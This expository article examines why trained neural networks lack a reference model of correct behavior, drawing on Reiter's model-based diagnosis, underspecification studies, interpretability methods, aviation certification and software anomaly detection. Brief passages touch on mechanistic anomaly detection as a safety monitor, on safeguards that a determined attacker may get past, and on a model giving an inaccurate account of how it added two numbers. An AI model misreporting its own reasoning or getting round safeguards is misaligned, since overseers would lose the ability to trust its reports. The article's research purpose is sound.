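# Learned mechanisms and the missing reference model of correct behavior in neural networks

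## What does a reference model of correct behavior do when a machine fails?

A reference model describes how a system behaves when it works correctly, so that people can compare this with what the system actually does. Examples include a circuit diagram that gives the function of each part and the table of normal values that a doctor uses to read a blood test. Engineered machines usually come with a reference model because somebody had to design them before building them. A trained neural network has none, because an optimization process sets the numbers that determine its behavior, and the people who run the process do not decide what any single part inside will do. When the network misbehaves, nobody can check its parts against a design to find the faulty one. AI safety researchers have proposed a substitute, mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses the internal processes active on a set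 of trusted inputs as the reference. Judging this substitute requires knowing what a reference model does, and model-based diagnosis, an older branch of artificial intelligence, gives the clearest account of that.

Model-based diagnosis developed in the 1970s and 1980s through programs for troubleshooting electronic circuits. Hamscher and Davis (1987) surveyed a number of these programs in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* and found that they used similar techniques despite having very different code. All of them relied on the fact that knowing how something should have worked helps to find out why it stopped working. One of the programs was Michael Genesereth's DART, whose approach he described in *The Use of Design Descriptions in Automated Diagnosis* (1984). He wrote the design of a circuit as sentences of formal logic and had a theorem prover work out which parts could account for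 a symptom.

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, turned this practice into a general theory, now usually called consistency-based diagnosis. He contrasted it with expert systems such as the medical program MYCIN, which encode experienced diagnosticians' rules of thumb (for example, that a symptom indicates a particular fault in 90% of cases) and represent little or nothing of the structure of the thing being diagnosed. Diagnosis from first principles works from the design and the symptom, and needs no record of past failures.

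### Reiter's theory

The theory has three ingredients. The system description is a set of logical sentences stating how the parts connect and what each part does when it works. The component list names the parts that might fail. The observations are logical sentences that record measurements.

The description uses a special predicate, AB, short for "abnormal", which Reiter borrowed from John McCarthy's work on common-sense reasoning. A typical sentence is

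ANDG(x) ∧ ¬AB(x) → out(x) = and(in1(x), in2(x))

or in words: if x is an and gate and x is not abnormal, then its output is the logical "and" of its two inputs. The condition "not abnormal" does the important work. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, shows why with a circuit of two gates. If the description says flatly that each gate works, a broken circuit simply contradicts it, and from a contradiction nothing useful follows. With the condition in place, the contradiction appears only when one adds the assumption that the gates are normal, and dropping that assumption for the right gate removes it.

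A diagnostician therefore starts by assuming ¬AB(c) for every component c. If the description, the observations and these assumptions are consistent together, nothing is wrong. If they are inconsistent, the system is faulty, and a diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ}

is consistent, where SD is the system description and OBS the observations. "Minimal" means that no smaller set inside Δ would do. Without that requirement, "everything is broken" would be an acceptable answer to every failure.

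Diagnosis starts from a default, here called the abnormality assumption, that a part works as described unless the observations force the opposite conclusion. Reiter proved that diagnoses correspond one to one with the conclusions of a system of default logic, in which a belief holds until evidence overturns it. A new measurement can rule out every diagnosis that fit the earlier observations.

In this form, AB(x) does not specify how a broken part behaves. A faulty AND gate may output anything, including the right answer on some inputs. Adding sentences about how parts fail can sometimes rule out some diagnoses. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, give the example of two inverters in a row, each of which should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input is 0, so the final output should be 0, but it is 1. If only correct behavior is described, either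 inverter may be broken, or both. Suppose a broken inverter either always outputs 0 or passes its input through unchanged. If the second inverter is broken, it must be passing its input through, since it outputs 1. The first must then be turning 0 into 1, which neither kind of broken inverter can do, so they cannot both be broken.

### A full adder with two wrong outputs

Reiter's main example, taken from Genesereth, is a full adder, the circuit that adds one column of a binary sum. It takes the column's two digits and the carry from the previous column, and produces a sum digit and a carry for the next column. Two of its five gates, X1 and X2, are exclusive-OR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1. A1 and A2 are AND gates, and O1 is an OR gate. X1 and A1 both receive the two digits. X2 and A2 both receive the output of X1 and the incoming carry. X2 produces the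 sum digit. O1 receives the outputs of A1 and A2 and produces the outgoing carry.

Now somebody feeds the physical circuit the digits 1 and 0 with an incoming carry of 1. According to the description, X1 should output 1, since exactly one of its inputs is 1. X2 receives 1 and 1 and should output 0. A1 receives 1 and 0 and should output 0. A2 receives 1 and 1 and should output 1, so O1 should output 1. The sum should therefore be 0 and the carry 1, which is correct because 1 + 0 + 1 is 2, or 10 in binary. The circuit gives a sum of 1 and a carry of 0, so both outputs are wrong.

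The next step is to find which assumptions of normality cannot all be true given these readings. The sum should be 0 if X1 and X2 are both normal, whatever the other gates do. Since it is 1, at least one of X1 and X2 is abnormal, and {X1, X2} is what Reiter, following Johan de Kleer, calls a conflict set. Deriving the expected carry requires only that X1, A2 and O1 are normal. A1 is not needed, because an or gate with a 1 on one input outputs 1 whatever the other input is. So {X1, A2, O1} is also a conflict set. These two are the only minimal conflict sets.

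Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one member with every conflict set. X1 belongs to both sets, so {X1} is a diagnosis. If X1 is normal, X2 must be abnormal to account for the sum, and either A2 or O1 must be abnormal to account for the carry. This gives {X2, O1} and {X2, A2}, which with {X1} are the paper's three diagnoses. We can check each diagnosis by filling in the value at every gate. An asterisk marks a gate whose output is wrong for the inputs it receives.

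| Gate | By the design | X1 faulty | X2 and O1 faulty | X2 and A2 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0* | 1 | 1 |
| X2 (sum) | 0 | 1 | 1* | 1* |
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0* |
| O1 (carry) | 1 | 0 | 0* | 0 |

In the column for X1, one faulty gate causes both wrong outputs, while X2, A2 and O1 work correctly on bad input. Reiter prefers this diagnosis because components normally fail independently, which makes one failure more likely than two at once. Measuring X1's output would separate {X1} from the other two diagnoses, since the output must be 0 if X1 alone is broken and 1 under either of the others. The engineer knows where to measure only because the description gives a value for a point that nobody has measured yet.

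Reiter also gave a procedure for finding all such sets in larger systems. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, found that its shortcuts could miss a diagnosis, and corrected them. The definition of a diagnosis did not need correcting and is still in use. Hipler, Leucker and Rodler (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA*, build it into software that monitors a machine while it runs. Their worked example is an alarm system for a room of refrigerated medicine, where the sentences are about temperature differences and averages, not logic gates.

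### Removing the sentences about correct behavior

Hipler and colleagues divide the system description into sentences that mention AB, which state what each component does when normal, and general knowledge, such as the connections. In the adder's description, only three sentences mention AB, one for each type of gate. The rest gives each gate's type, the connections from outputs to inputs, the allowed values of the circuit inputs (0 or 1), and the laws of Boolean algebra.

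Suppose someone deletes only the sentence about or gates. The wrong carry no longer conflicts with anything, since O1 may now output any value and still count as normal. {X1, X2} remains as the only minimal conflict set, so the diagnoses become {X1} and {X2}. Neither includes O1, although it may well be the broken part.

If the other two sentences are also deleted, AB no longer occurs anywhere in the description, and the assumption that all five gates are normal adds nothing that could contradict a measurement. For any given inputs, the full description allowed only one of the four possible pairs of outputs, but the reduced description allows all four. Reiter proved that the empty set is the only diagnosis whenever the observations are consistent with every component being normal. The diagnosis for the adder, and for any other circuit with the same wiring, is therefore that nothing is wrong,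 unless the readings contradict the description of the wiring. This happens if the two ends of one wire show different values. The sentence about that wire doesn't contain AB, so there is no assumption to retract, and by another of Reiter's results no diagnosis exists, so again no gate is identified as faulty.

Without the reference model of correct behavior, we still have the gates, the wiring and the measurements, but nothing distinguishes a faulty gate from a working one. Adding a list of known failures would not restore that distinction, because a sentence such as "an abnormal gate is stuck at 0" has consequences only for gates already assumed to be abnormal. No measurement could contradict the default assumption that every gate is normal.

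### Faults and design errors

A machine can fail because a part departs from its design or because the design itself is wrong. Consistency-based diagnosis finds only departures from the design. De Kleer and colleagues define the task as finding out why a "correctly designed system" does not work as intended.

Suppose the designer of the adder mistakenly drew O1 as an and gate, and the factory built exactly what was on the drawing. With inputs 1, 0, 1 the circuit gives sum 0 and carry 0, which is wrong because 1 + 0 + 1 is not 0. But the description also defines O1 as an and gate, so the observations agree with it and the only diagnosis is the empty set. Somebody can notice the error only by adding a statement that is not on the drawing, namely that the device should add.

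The slip can also do harm in the other direction. Suppose the drawing wrongly shows O1 as an and gate, but the builder knew better and fitted an or gate. The circuit adds correctly and outputs carry 1. According to the description, O1 can output 1 only if both its inputs are 1, but a normal A1 outputs 0 here. The diagnoses are therefore {A1} and {O1}, and a technician who changed O1 to match the drawing would break a working adder.

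When a model and the object it describes disagree, logic alone cannot determine which one to correct. According to *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987), the choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. A troubleshooter presumes that the model is right and treats every difference as a malfunction, while a scientist forming a theory presumes that the object is right and treats every difference as a reason to change the model. Both make the same comparison, but they can interpret the result only after deciding which of the two to trust.

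The component list also depends, to a lesser degree, on the designer's choices. Hamscher and Davis point out that a program can only propose faults in parts that its model represents. A circuit board may fail because a metal track on it has cracked, but the program will never propose that fault if the model has no component for the track. A splash of solder that joins two separate wires is harder to handle, because the faulty part should not exist at all. Reiter concedes that his theory cannot cover such faults, since it needs a fixed list of possible faulty components in advance. Engineers keep the list manageable by considering what they could repair. They have little reason to model each transistor on a chip that a technician will replace whole.

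### What a trained network has, and what it lacks

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias, which is usually counted among the weights. It then applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. The numbers that the neurons produce for a particular input are the network's activations. Large networks have billions of weights or more.

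Training, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights, which start out random. As the network processes examples, a formula called the loss computes a single number for how far its outputs are from the wanted ones. An algorithm works out which way to nudge each weight to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. The loss measures only the network's outputs and doesn't specify what any neuron inside should do.

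Two neural networks can compute exclusive-or correctly while their inner neurons produce different values. One network has two inner neurons, max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1), and outputs the first minus twice the second. Another has max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), and outputs their sum. Both networks are right on all four inputs, so both have zero loss. When a and b are both 1, the inner neurons produce 2 and 1 in the first network and 0 and 0 in the second. An engineer who reads 2 and 1 off a trained network cannot tell from the loss whether those values are correct, because these neurons have no correct values. The networks have different mechanisms, where a mechanism is the part or pattern of computation that produces a given behavior on a given input, and training may produce either one.

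Neural networks provide most of what Reiter's method requires, and some of it is easier to get than in a circuit. Anyone who holds the weights can observe every activation without a probe, and the connections are known exactly. Listing the components neuron by neuron is also easy, but nothing guarantees that neurons are the right units, just as chips were not the right units for finding the cracked track.

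The sentence "this neuron outputs max(0, a + b − 1)" looks like one of Reiter's sentences about a normal gate, but an engineer gets it by reading the weights of the network under examination. A sentence obtained this way is true whether training produced good or bad weights, and no activation can conflict with it unless there is a hardware or software error. If training had left the bias at 0, the sentence would be "this neuron outputs max(0, a + b)", and it would be just as true.

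When people do not understand how a learned classifier works, Bertossi writes, they also ask which feature of the input led to a given output. They can answer this without a reference model because they assume the system is working properly, which someone diagnosing a fault cannot assume.

A reference need not come from a designer. Nobody designed the heart, but one of Reiter's examples of a system description is that an adult's heart normally beats 70 to 90 times a minute. Doctors know this from other hearts, so they can tell when a patient's pulse is outside the normal range. For the inner parts of a trained network, we lack a description of what a part normally does that comes from a source other than the part itself.

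## What does training supply in place of a design specification?

Developers specify a network's loss, training data and architecture before they train it, and the largest laboratories also publish documents on how the finished system should behave. Each of these rules out some networks, so each could form part of a reference model. But for them to serve as a system description in Reiter's sense, at least one would have to state what a given part inside the network should do.

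### What developers write down

The loss gives a standard for outputs. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if p is 1 and grows as p falls. Reordering the 512 neurons in a layer, and moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it, changes neither the outputs nor the loss. There are 512! possible orderings, which is more than 10^1166. They all carry out the same computation under different labels, so nobody can derive a job for neuron number 17 from the loss. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which favors some mechanisms over others but doesn't specify a purpose for any of them.

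Training data specify the wanted output only for the examples they contain. For example, a network might have ten inputs and one output, each 0 or 1, and data that cover 1,000 of the 1,024 possible input combinations. The outputs for the other 24 can be anything, so 2^24 functions, about 16.8 million, fit the data perfectly. For text or images, the data cover a tiny share of the possible inputs. The data can also be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, are errors. When a network's output differs from a label, an engineer therefore has to work out which is wrong, as a technician does when a circuit differs from its drawing.

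Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately. This architecture determines which values can reach which part of the network, much as the description of the adder would if it left out how normal gates behave.

A part of a network may not do the job its name suggests. In a mixture-of-experts network, each layer contains several blocks called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to a few of them. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Albert Jiang and colleagues checked whether the eight experts in each layer of their model specialized by topic, and found no obvious pattern. The router sent text from biology abstracts and philosophy papers to the experts in very similar proportions. The patterns that did appear had more to do with syntax,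 such as the indentation in code.

The laboratories' behavior documents come closest to what people ordinarily mean by a specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". Part of it ranks instructions, so that a model can tell which to follow when OpenAI, a software developer and a user give conflicting ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior the company intends for its model Claude, and describes itself as playing a crucial role in training.

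These documents state what the device is for, which the adder's drawing did not. A reader can compare a reply with the text and conclude that the reply is wrong, even if the training data encouraged it. But the documents describe only the model as a whole. In Reiter's terms, the component list has one entry, so the only possible diagnosis of a bad reply is that the model is abnormal.

### The same training, different networks

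*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance events in training. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The training procedure had not determined how a network should handle such images, so accuracy on them depended much more on the seed.

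In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these pairs, accuracy varied much more, from 0% to 66.2%. Some copies had apparently learned to rely heavily on whether the two sentences share the same words, which works well enough on the standard test.

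In both experiments the networks eventually gave different answers, so a better test could in principle tell them apart. No test of their answers can tell apart networks that are right on every input, like the two for exclusive-or. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that training can give such networks different algorithms. They trained small transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 58, for example, 58 + 3 gives 2.

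Both algorithms in their paper place the numbers around a circle, so that a number a sits at the angle ωa, where ω is 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

and then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos ω(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

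The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The line from the center through the midpoint has the angle ω(a + b)/2, or the angle directly opposite, so it still contains the information about the sum. But the midpoint's distance from the center depends on how far apart a and b are. The score is roughly

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos ω(a + b − c)

For the numbers 0 and 1 with k = 1, the first factor is almost 1. For 0 and 29, which are nearly opposite each other on the circle, it is about 0.03, and the signal almost disappears. A network of this type compensates by using several values of k, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

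Because of the extra factor, researchers can tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the scores depend on the distance between a and b, even though the highest score picks out the right answer in both cases. Zhong and colleagues found Clock-like behavior in networks with ordinary attention and Pizza-like behavior in networks whose attention averaged the positions. When they varied attention strength and network width, the networks switched fairly abruptly from one type to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel.

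Later work disputes how deep the difference goes. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out one abstract procedure. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of roughly suitable candidates, and combining several circles leaves only the right one. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied all the neurons belonging to one circle as a group. They concluded that networks with ordinary attention and networks with averaging attention build equivalent representations and use the same algorithm.

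If they are right, the prospects for a reference model are somewhat better than the original paper suggested. Engineers might learn what a modular adder normally does inside by studying other networks, as doctors learned what a normal pulse is by measuring many people. But the shared procedure is quite abstract. It doesn't specify which values of k a network uses, and these vary with the random seed, so the correct activation of a particular neuron remains undefined. Another limitation is that the evidence comes from a task mathematicians already understood completely.

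Ordinary addition in language models is less tidy. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found a version of the Clock in three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and described something different. To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit must be 5. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described carrying the 1, as children learn to do in school. The school method is a perfectly good specification of addition, and an engineer who used it as a reference for the model's internals would find faults everywhere. (Whether several explanations can fit one and the same network is a separate problem.)

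### Aviation rules without a line to trace

In aviation, the missing specification affects what a manufacturer may put in an aircraft. Conventional aircraft software follows a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, under which developers trace code to the requirements it implements. If code has no matching requirement, either somebody forgot to write the requirement down or the code should not be there. Engineers also measure how much of the code runs when they test it against the requirements, because code that never runs in these tests may do something nobody asked for.

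In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain why neither check works for a neural network. People cannot interpret individual weights, which limits how far anyone can link them to requirements. The coverage measure fails because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

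The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an approach called learning assurance. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA keeps the system-level requirements but accepts that the layers relying on learning need different methods. For these, it wants evidence that the data are correct, complete and representative, that the network performs well enough on data it has not seen, and that it is robust in all foreseeable conditions. This evidence replaces a trace from each weight to a requirement. The developer must also define an operational design domain, the range of conditions the learned component has to handle. For a camera system that finds the runway, this might include the altitude range, runway types and weather. The domain then guides data collection and monitoring in service.

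Bezzecchi and colleagues describe another form of traceability, in which records run from the raw data through the training runs to the version of the network installed in the aircraft. They expect these records to help engineers find the root causes of anomalies, which seems plausible for some faults. If the camera system misses snow-covered runways, the records may show that the data contained hardly any snow. But the records describe how the network was produced, not how it works. The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained would have had records that differed only in the seed, which would not have explained why one handled pixelated images better than another.

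EASA (2026) published the latest version of the guidance, Proposed Issue 03, on June 3, 2026, and took comments on it until August 12. It extends the scope to reinforcement learning (training by reward), symbolic AI, and systems that operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, reports that the document uses the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. So the developer now shows that an output occurred within the conditions the system was built for, whereas an engineer could once point to the rule that produced it.

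In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) explained that it may be difficult to describe learned behavior fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts, as developers do for conventional systems. The substitute is also incomplete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies the links from the operational domain to the neural network as a key remaining challenge, and notes that the guidance offers only limited help with them.

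Concept papers are not binding, but in November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications in a formal notice, NPA 2025-07. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains of aviation. Meanwhile, regulators limit the harm a failure could do. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components are below the two highest levels of criticality. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration agreed on a way to approve a small network from Collins that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, who makes the decision.

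Throughout, the learned component is treated as a single unit. A standard under development in Europe and the United States groups the network with its input and output processing into a "machine learning constituent", which developers verify against its requirements. Similarly, a technician who replaces a whole chip doesn't need to model its transistors. This approach works if a better replacement is available, but a developer whose network has failed usually has to train another one, with the same uncertainty about what will be inside.

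### Giving the parts a job

Some researchers have tried to restore the missing specification by assigning roles to the parts of a network. *Tracr* (2023), by David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind, presents the most complete method, which uses no training. A compiler turns a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what the layers of a transformer can do.

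One simple program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that were x. Its first step marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and its second step averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr assigns the first step to an MLP layer and the second to an attention layer, and stores each intermediate result in its own place. For the text "xacx", the marks should be 1, 0, 0, 1 and the final output 0.5. If damage to the weights changes the final output to 0.75, an engineer can check the marks. If they are 1, 0, 1, 1, the marking step is faulty and the averaging step correctly averaged bad input. The engineer has a full system description in Reiter's sense, which predicts a value inside the network from the program and not from the weights under examination.

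Somebody has to write a RASP program before Tracr can compile it into a network. Lindner and colleagues demonstrated Tracr on tasks such as counting tokens, sorting, and checking whether brackets match. Nobody can write a RASP program that holds a conversation, and people train networks for the tasks they cannot program. The compiled networks are still useful for testing interpretability tools, since the right answer is known.

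The loss can also specify the desired mechanism. *InterpBench* (Rohan Gupta and colleagues, 2024) does this by building on a technique called interchange intervention training. The researchers begin with a diagram of the steps that the network should carry out and assign each step to a part of the network. During training, they copy a part's activations from one input into the computation for another. The loss is lower when the output changes as the diagram predicts, and higher when parts outside the diagram affect the output. The resulting networks keep the assigned structure, and their weights are more like those of normally trained networks. Training can therefore constrain a network's internal parts, although the usual loss does not. But the method needs the diagram in advance, and no one has a diagram for most of what a large language model does.

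OpenAI has taken the opposite approach, in which training still determines the mechanism but is constrained to produce one that people can read. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models with similar prediction quality.

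One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, early neurons detect a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. A person can follow the whole process, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability.

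A readable mechanism is still not a specification, because the researchers get the description from the network itself. In another of their tasks, the model decides how many brackets should close a nested list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Their description of the mechanism was accurate, and the mechanism counts as defective only because the rules of Python determine how many brackets a list needs. Sparsity helps to find the part of the network that breaks such rules, but there are no comparable rules for many other things that language models do.

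The most recent approach assigns parts of the network by subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, presents a way to give some users access to dangerous knowledge while withholding it from others. Ordinary safeguards do little for this purpose. Anthropic explains in an article about the work that training a model to refuse and screening its outputs both leave the knowledge in the model, where a determined attacker may still reach it.

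The method, Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds modules to the network and reserves each one for a category of sensitive material. During training, it selects which parts of the network to update based on the category of the text, so that the knowledge collects in the intended module. The developer can later switch a module off. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that, in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, a single network trained this way could approximate several networks, each trained with a different category of data left out. The paper describes the research as preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models.

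The method takes much less computation than training a separate network for each group of users. However, developers must choose the categories before training and sort the data into them, so a danger that nobody anticipated will have no module.

GRAM restores a small part of a real specification. If one module is for virology, the developer can say in advance that the network with that module off should do about as well on virology as one never trained on the virology data. This requirement comes from the developer's plan, and a measurement can show whether the network meets it. The plan specifies where the knowledge should go but not how the network should use it, so training still determines the mechanism inside the module. If the network still answered virology questions well with the module off, the developer would know that the separation had failed, but would have to search billions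 of shared weights for the reason without any further description of what those weights should be doing.

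## How have engineers looked for faults when no specification was available?

Much software has no written specification or an outdated one, and the people who work on a large program usually know only parts of it. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) wrote that the biggest obstacle to finding errors in an operating system is knowing which rules the code has to follow. From the 1990s, researchers in computer security and software engineering used typical behavior as the reference instead. They recorded what a program usually does, or what most of its code does, and examined the exceptions.

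### Recording normal runs

In an early example, *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues wanted to detect break-ins without knowing in advance what they would look like. They monitored Unix programs that run with full privileges, since an attacker who takes over such a program can do a lot of damage. They recorded normal runs of these programs, whereas other researchers had written formal descriptions of what the programs were allowed to do.

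Their method looks only at system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. Suppose a normal run makes these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

For each call, the method records which calls came one, two and three places later. "Open" occurs twice here, so either "read" or "getrlimit" may come directly after it. If a later run has "open" in place of the fourth call, four of its pairs are not in the records, including "open" directly followed by "open". A run of eight calls contains 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 such pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%. The method ignores everything else, including which file the program opens.

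The main test was on sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers wrote 112 messages to cover as many normal variations as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the records contained only about 1,500 entries, and hardly any new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Normal runs of other programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against these records.

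The researchers then traced several attacks and one ordinary error. The rates below are for a window of eleven calls. The printing program, lpr, had its own set of normal records.

| Event | Outcome | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| syslog attack on sendmail, four runs | Break-in | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| sunsendmailcp attack on sendmail | Break-in | 5.2% |
| sm5x attack on sendmail | Failed | 2.7% |
| Two addresses forwarding mail to each other | No attacker involved | 2.3% |
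| lprcp attack on lpr | Break-in | 2.2% |
| sm565a attack on sendmail | Failed | 0.6% |
| decode attack on sendmail | Break-in | 0.3% |

All of these events left a trace, but Forrest and colleagues expected to miss attacks that work through normal calls. For example, an attacker may seize a file after a privileged program creates it but before the program restricts access to it. The program still makes its usual calls. The researchers also didn't know the false alarm rate in everyday use, because they had not yet studied a mail server with real users.

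### Properties that held in every run

The values of a program's variables can also serve as a reference. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) presented Daikon, a tool that looks for invariants, which are properties that hold every time a program reaches a certain point. Daikon tries a list of possible forms, such as "x is constant", "x is less than y" and "y = ax + b", on the variables available at the start and end of each procedure, and drops a property as soon as one run violates it.

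Some of the remaining properties are coincidences, so Daikon calculates how likely each would be if the values were random. Suppose x varies over a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, but is never 0 in s samples. The probability of this is

(1 − 1/r)^s

For r = 100 and 100 samples, it is 37%, which is too high to be worth reporting. It falls below the paper's 1% limit after 459 samples.

The researchers first tried Daikon on textbook programs that came with formal specifications, and it recovered every formally stated property in two chapters. One program adds up the elements of an array b of length n. Daikon found that the result equals the sum of the elements, and that n equals the length of b, which the program depends on but the textbook had left out. But it also reported that n is always between 7 and 13, which was true only because the researchers had used arrays of those lengths.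 Daikon no longer reported this property when they chose the test arrays differently.

In another experiment, the recorded runs contained a fault. Two programmers were extending a 563-line program that searches for a text pattern and replaces it. They expected one position marker to always be smaller than another when a certain procedure started, but Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal. They looked up the runs in which the two were equal and discovered that the program sometimes ran past the end of a 100-element array. Apparently nobody had noticed this error before, although the program came with 5,542 test cases. Daikon had not identified it as an error either, because the faulty runs were among those it learned from and the property it reported was loose enough to include them. The programmers found the fault because they had their own idea of what the code should do.

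Ernst and colleagues also compared 424 student solutions to the same exercise. They chose eight relevant properties from the solutions with perfect grades and counted how many each program had. Programs with higher grades tended to have more of them, but some correct programs lacked properties that others had, often because the student had calculated a value while printing it and never stored it in a variable. A reference based on how other programs work internally can therefore make a correct program look faulty, much as it could with the two networks for exclusive-or.

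Daikon gives people a list of properties to read. In *Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection*, Hangal and Lam (2002) used such properties to build DIDUCE, an alarm system for Java programs. For each expression it monitors, DIDUCE stores the first value in binary and tracks which bits have never changed. If a new value changes one of those bits, DIDUCE reports a violation and relaxes the property to allow the new value, so the same value does not cause a second alarm.

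DIDUCE ranks violations by how much they reduce the confidence in a property. Confidence is the number of times the program has evaluated the expression, divided by the number of values the property allows. If an expression has been 74 (1001010 in binary) a thousand times, the confidence is 1,000. If the next value is 60 (0111100), five bits have changed. The property now lets those five bits vary, so it allows 2^5 = 32 values, 30 of which have never occurred, and the confidence falls to about 31.

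Hangal and Lam tried DIDUCE on four Java programs with known or suspected errors, and it helped find the cause of a problem in each. In Java's library for secure connections, a call that reads data from the network had returned 74 in every successful run but returned a different number in a failing one. The programmer had wrongly assumed that this call always fills the space provided. In an email program, a character that had always been a space or a closing bracket turned out to be a line break. The fault was in a mail server on another machine, and DIDUCE detected the bad data where it entered the Java code, before the program crashed.

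The third program simulated computer memory, and nobody had an independent way to check its results. DIDUCE revealed two previously unknown errors in it and helped to explain three others. But in one run that the paper describes in detail, 40 violations reduced confidence by more than 100, and only one of them was an actual error, though it had the largest drop, over a million. The others were rare but legitimate events, some of which surprised the programmer. DIDUCE had also reported that the simulated time once went backwards, which was caused by another bug, but nobody noticed the warning because it came early in the run, among many others.

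### Rules that most of the code follows

Engler and colleagues looked for unusual code without running it. Their tool reads the source code and works out what the programmers must have believed. One Linux driver, for instance, checks whether a pointer called "card" is null (points to nothing) and, if it is, prints an error message that includes a number stored in "card". The check implies that the pointer is null at that point, but reading the number implies that it is not. The code is wrong whichever belief is correct.

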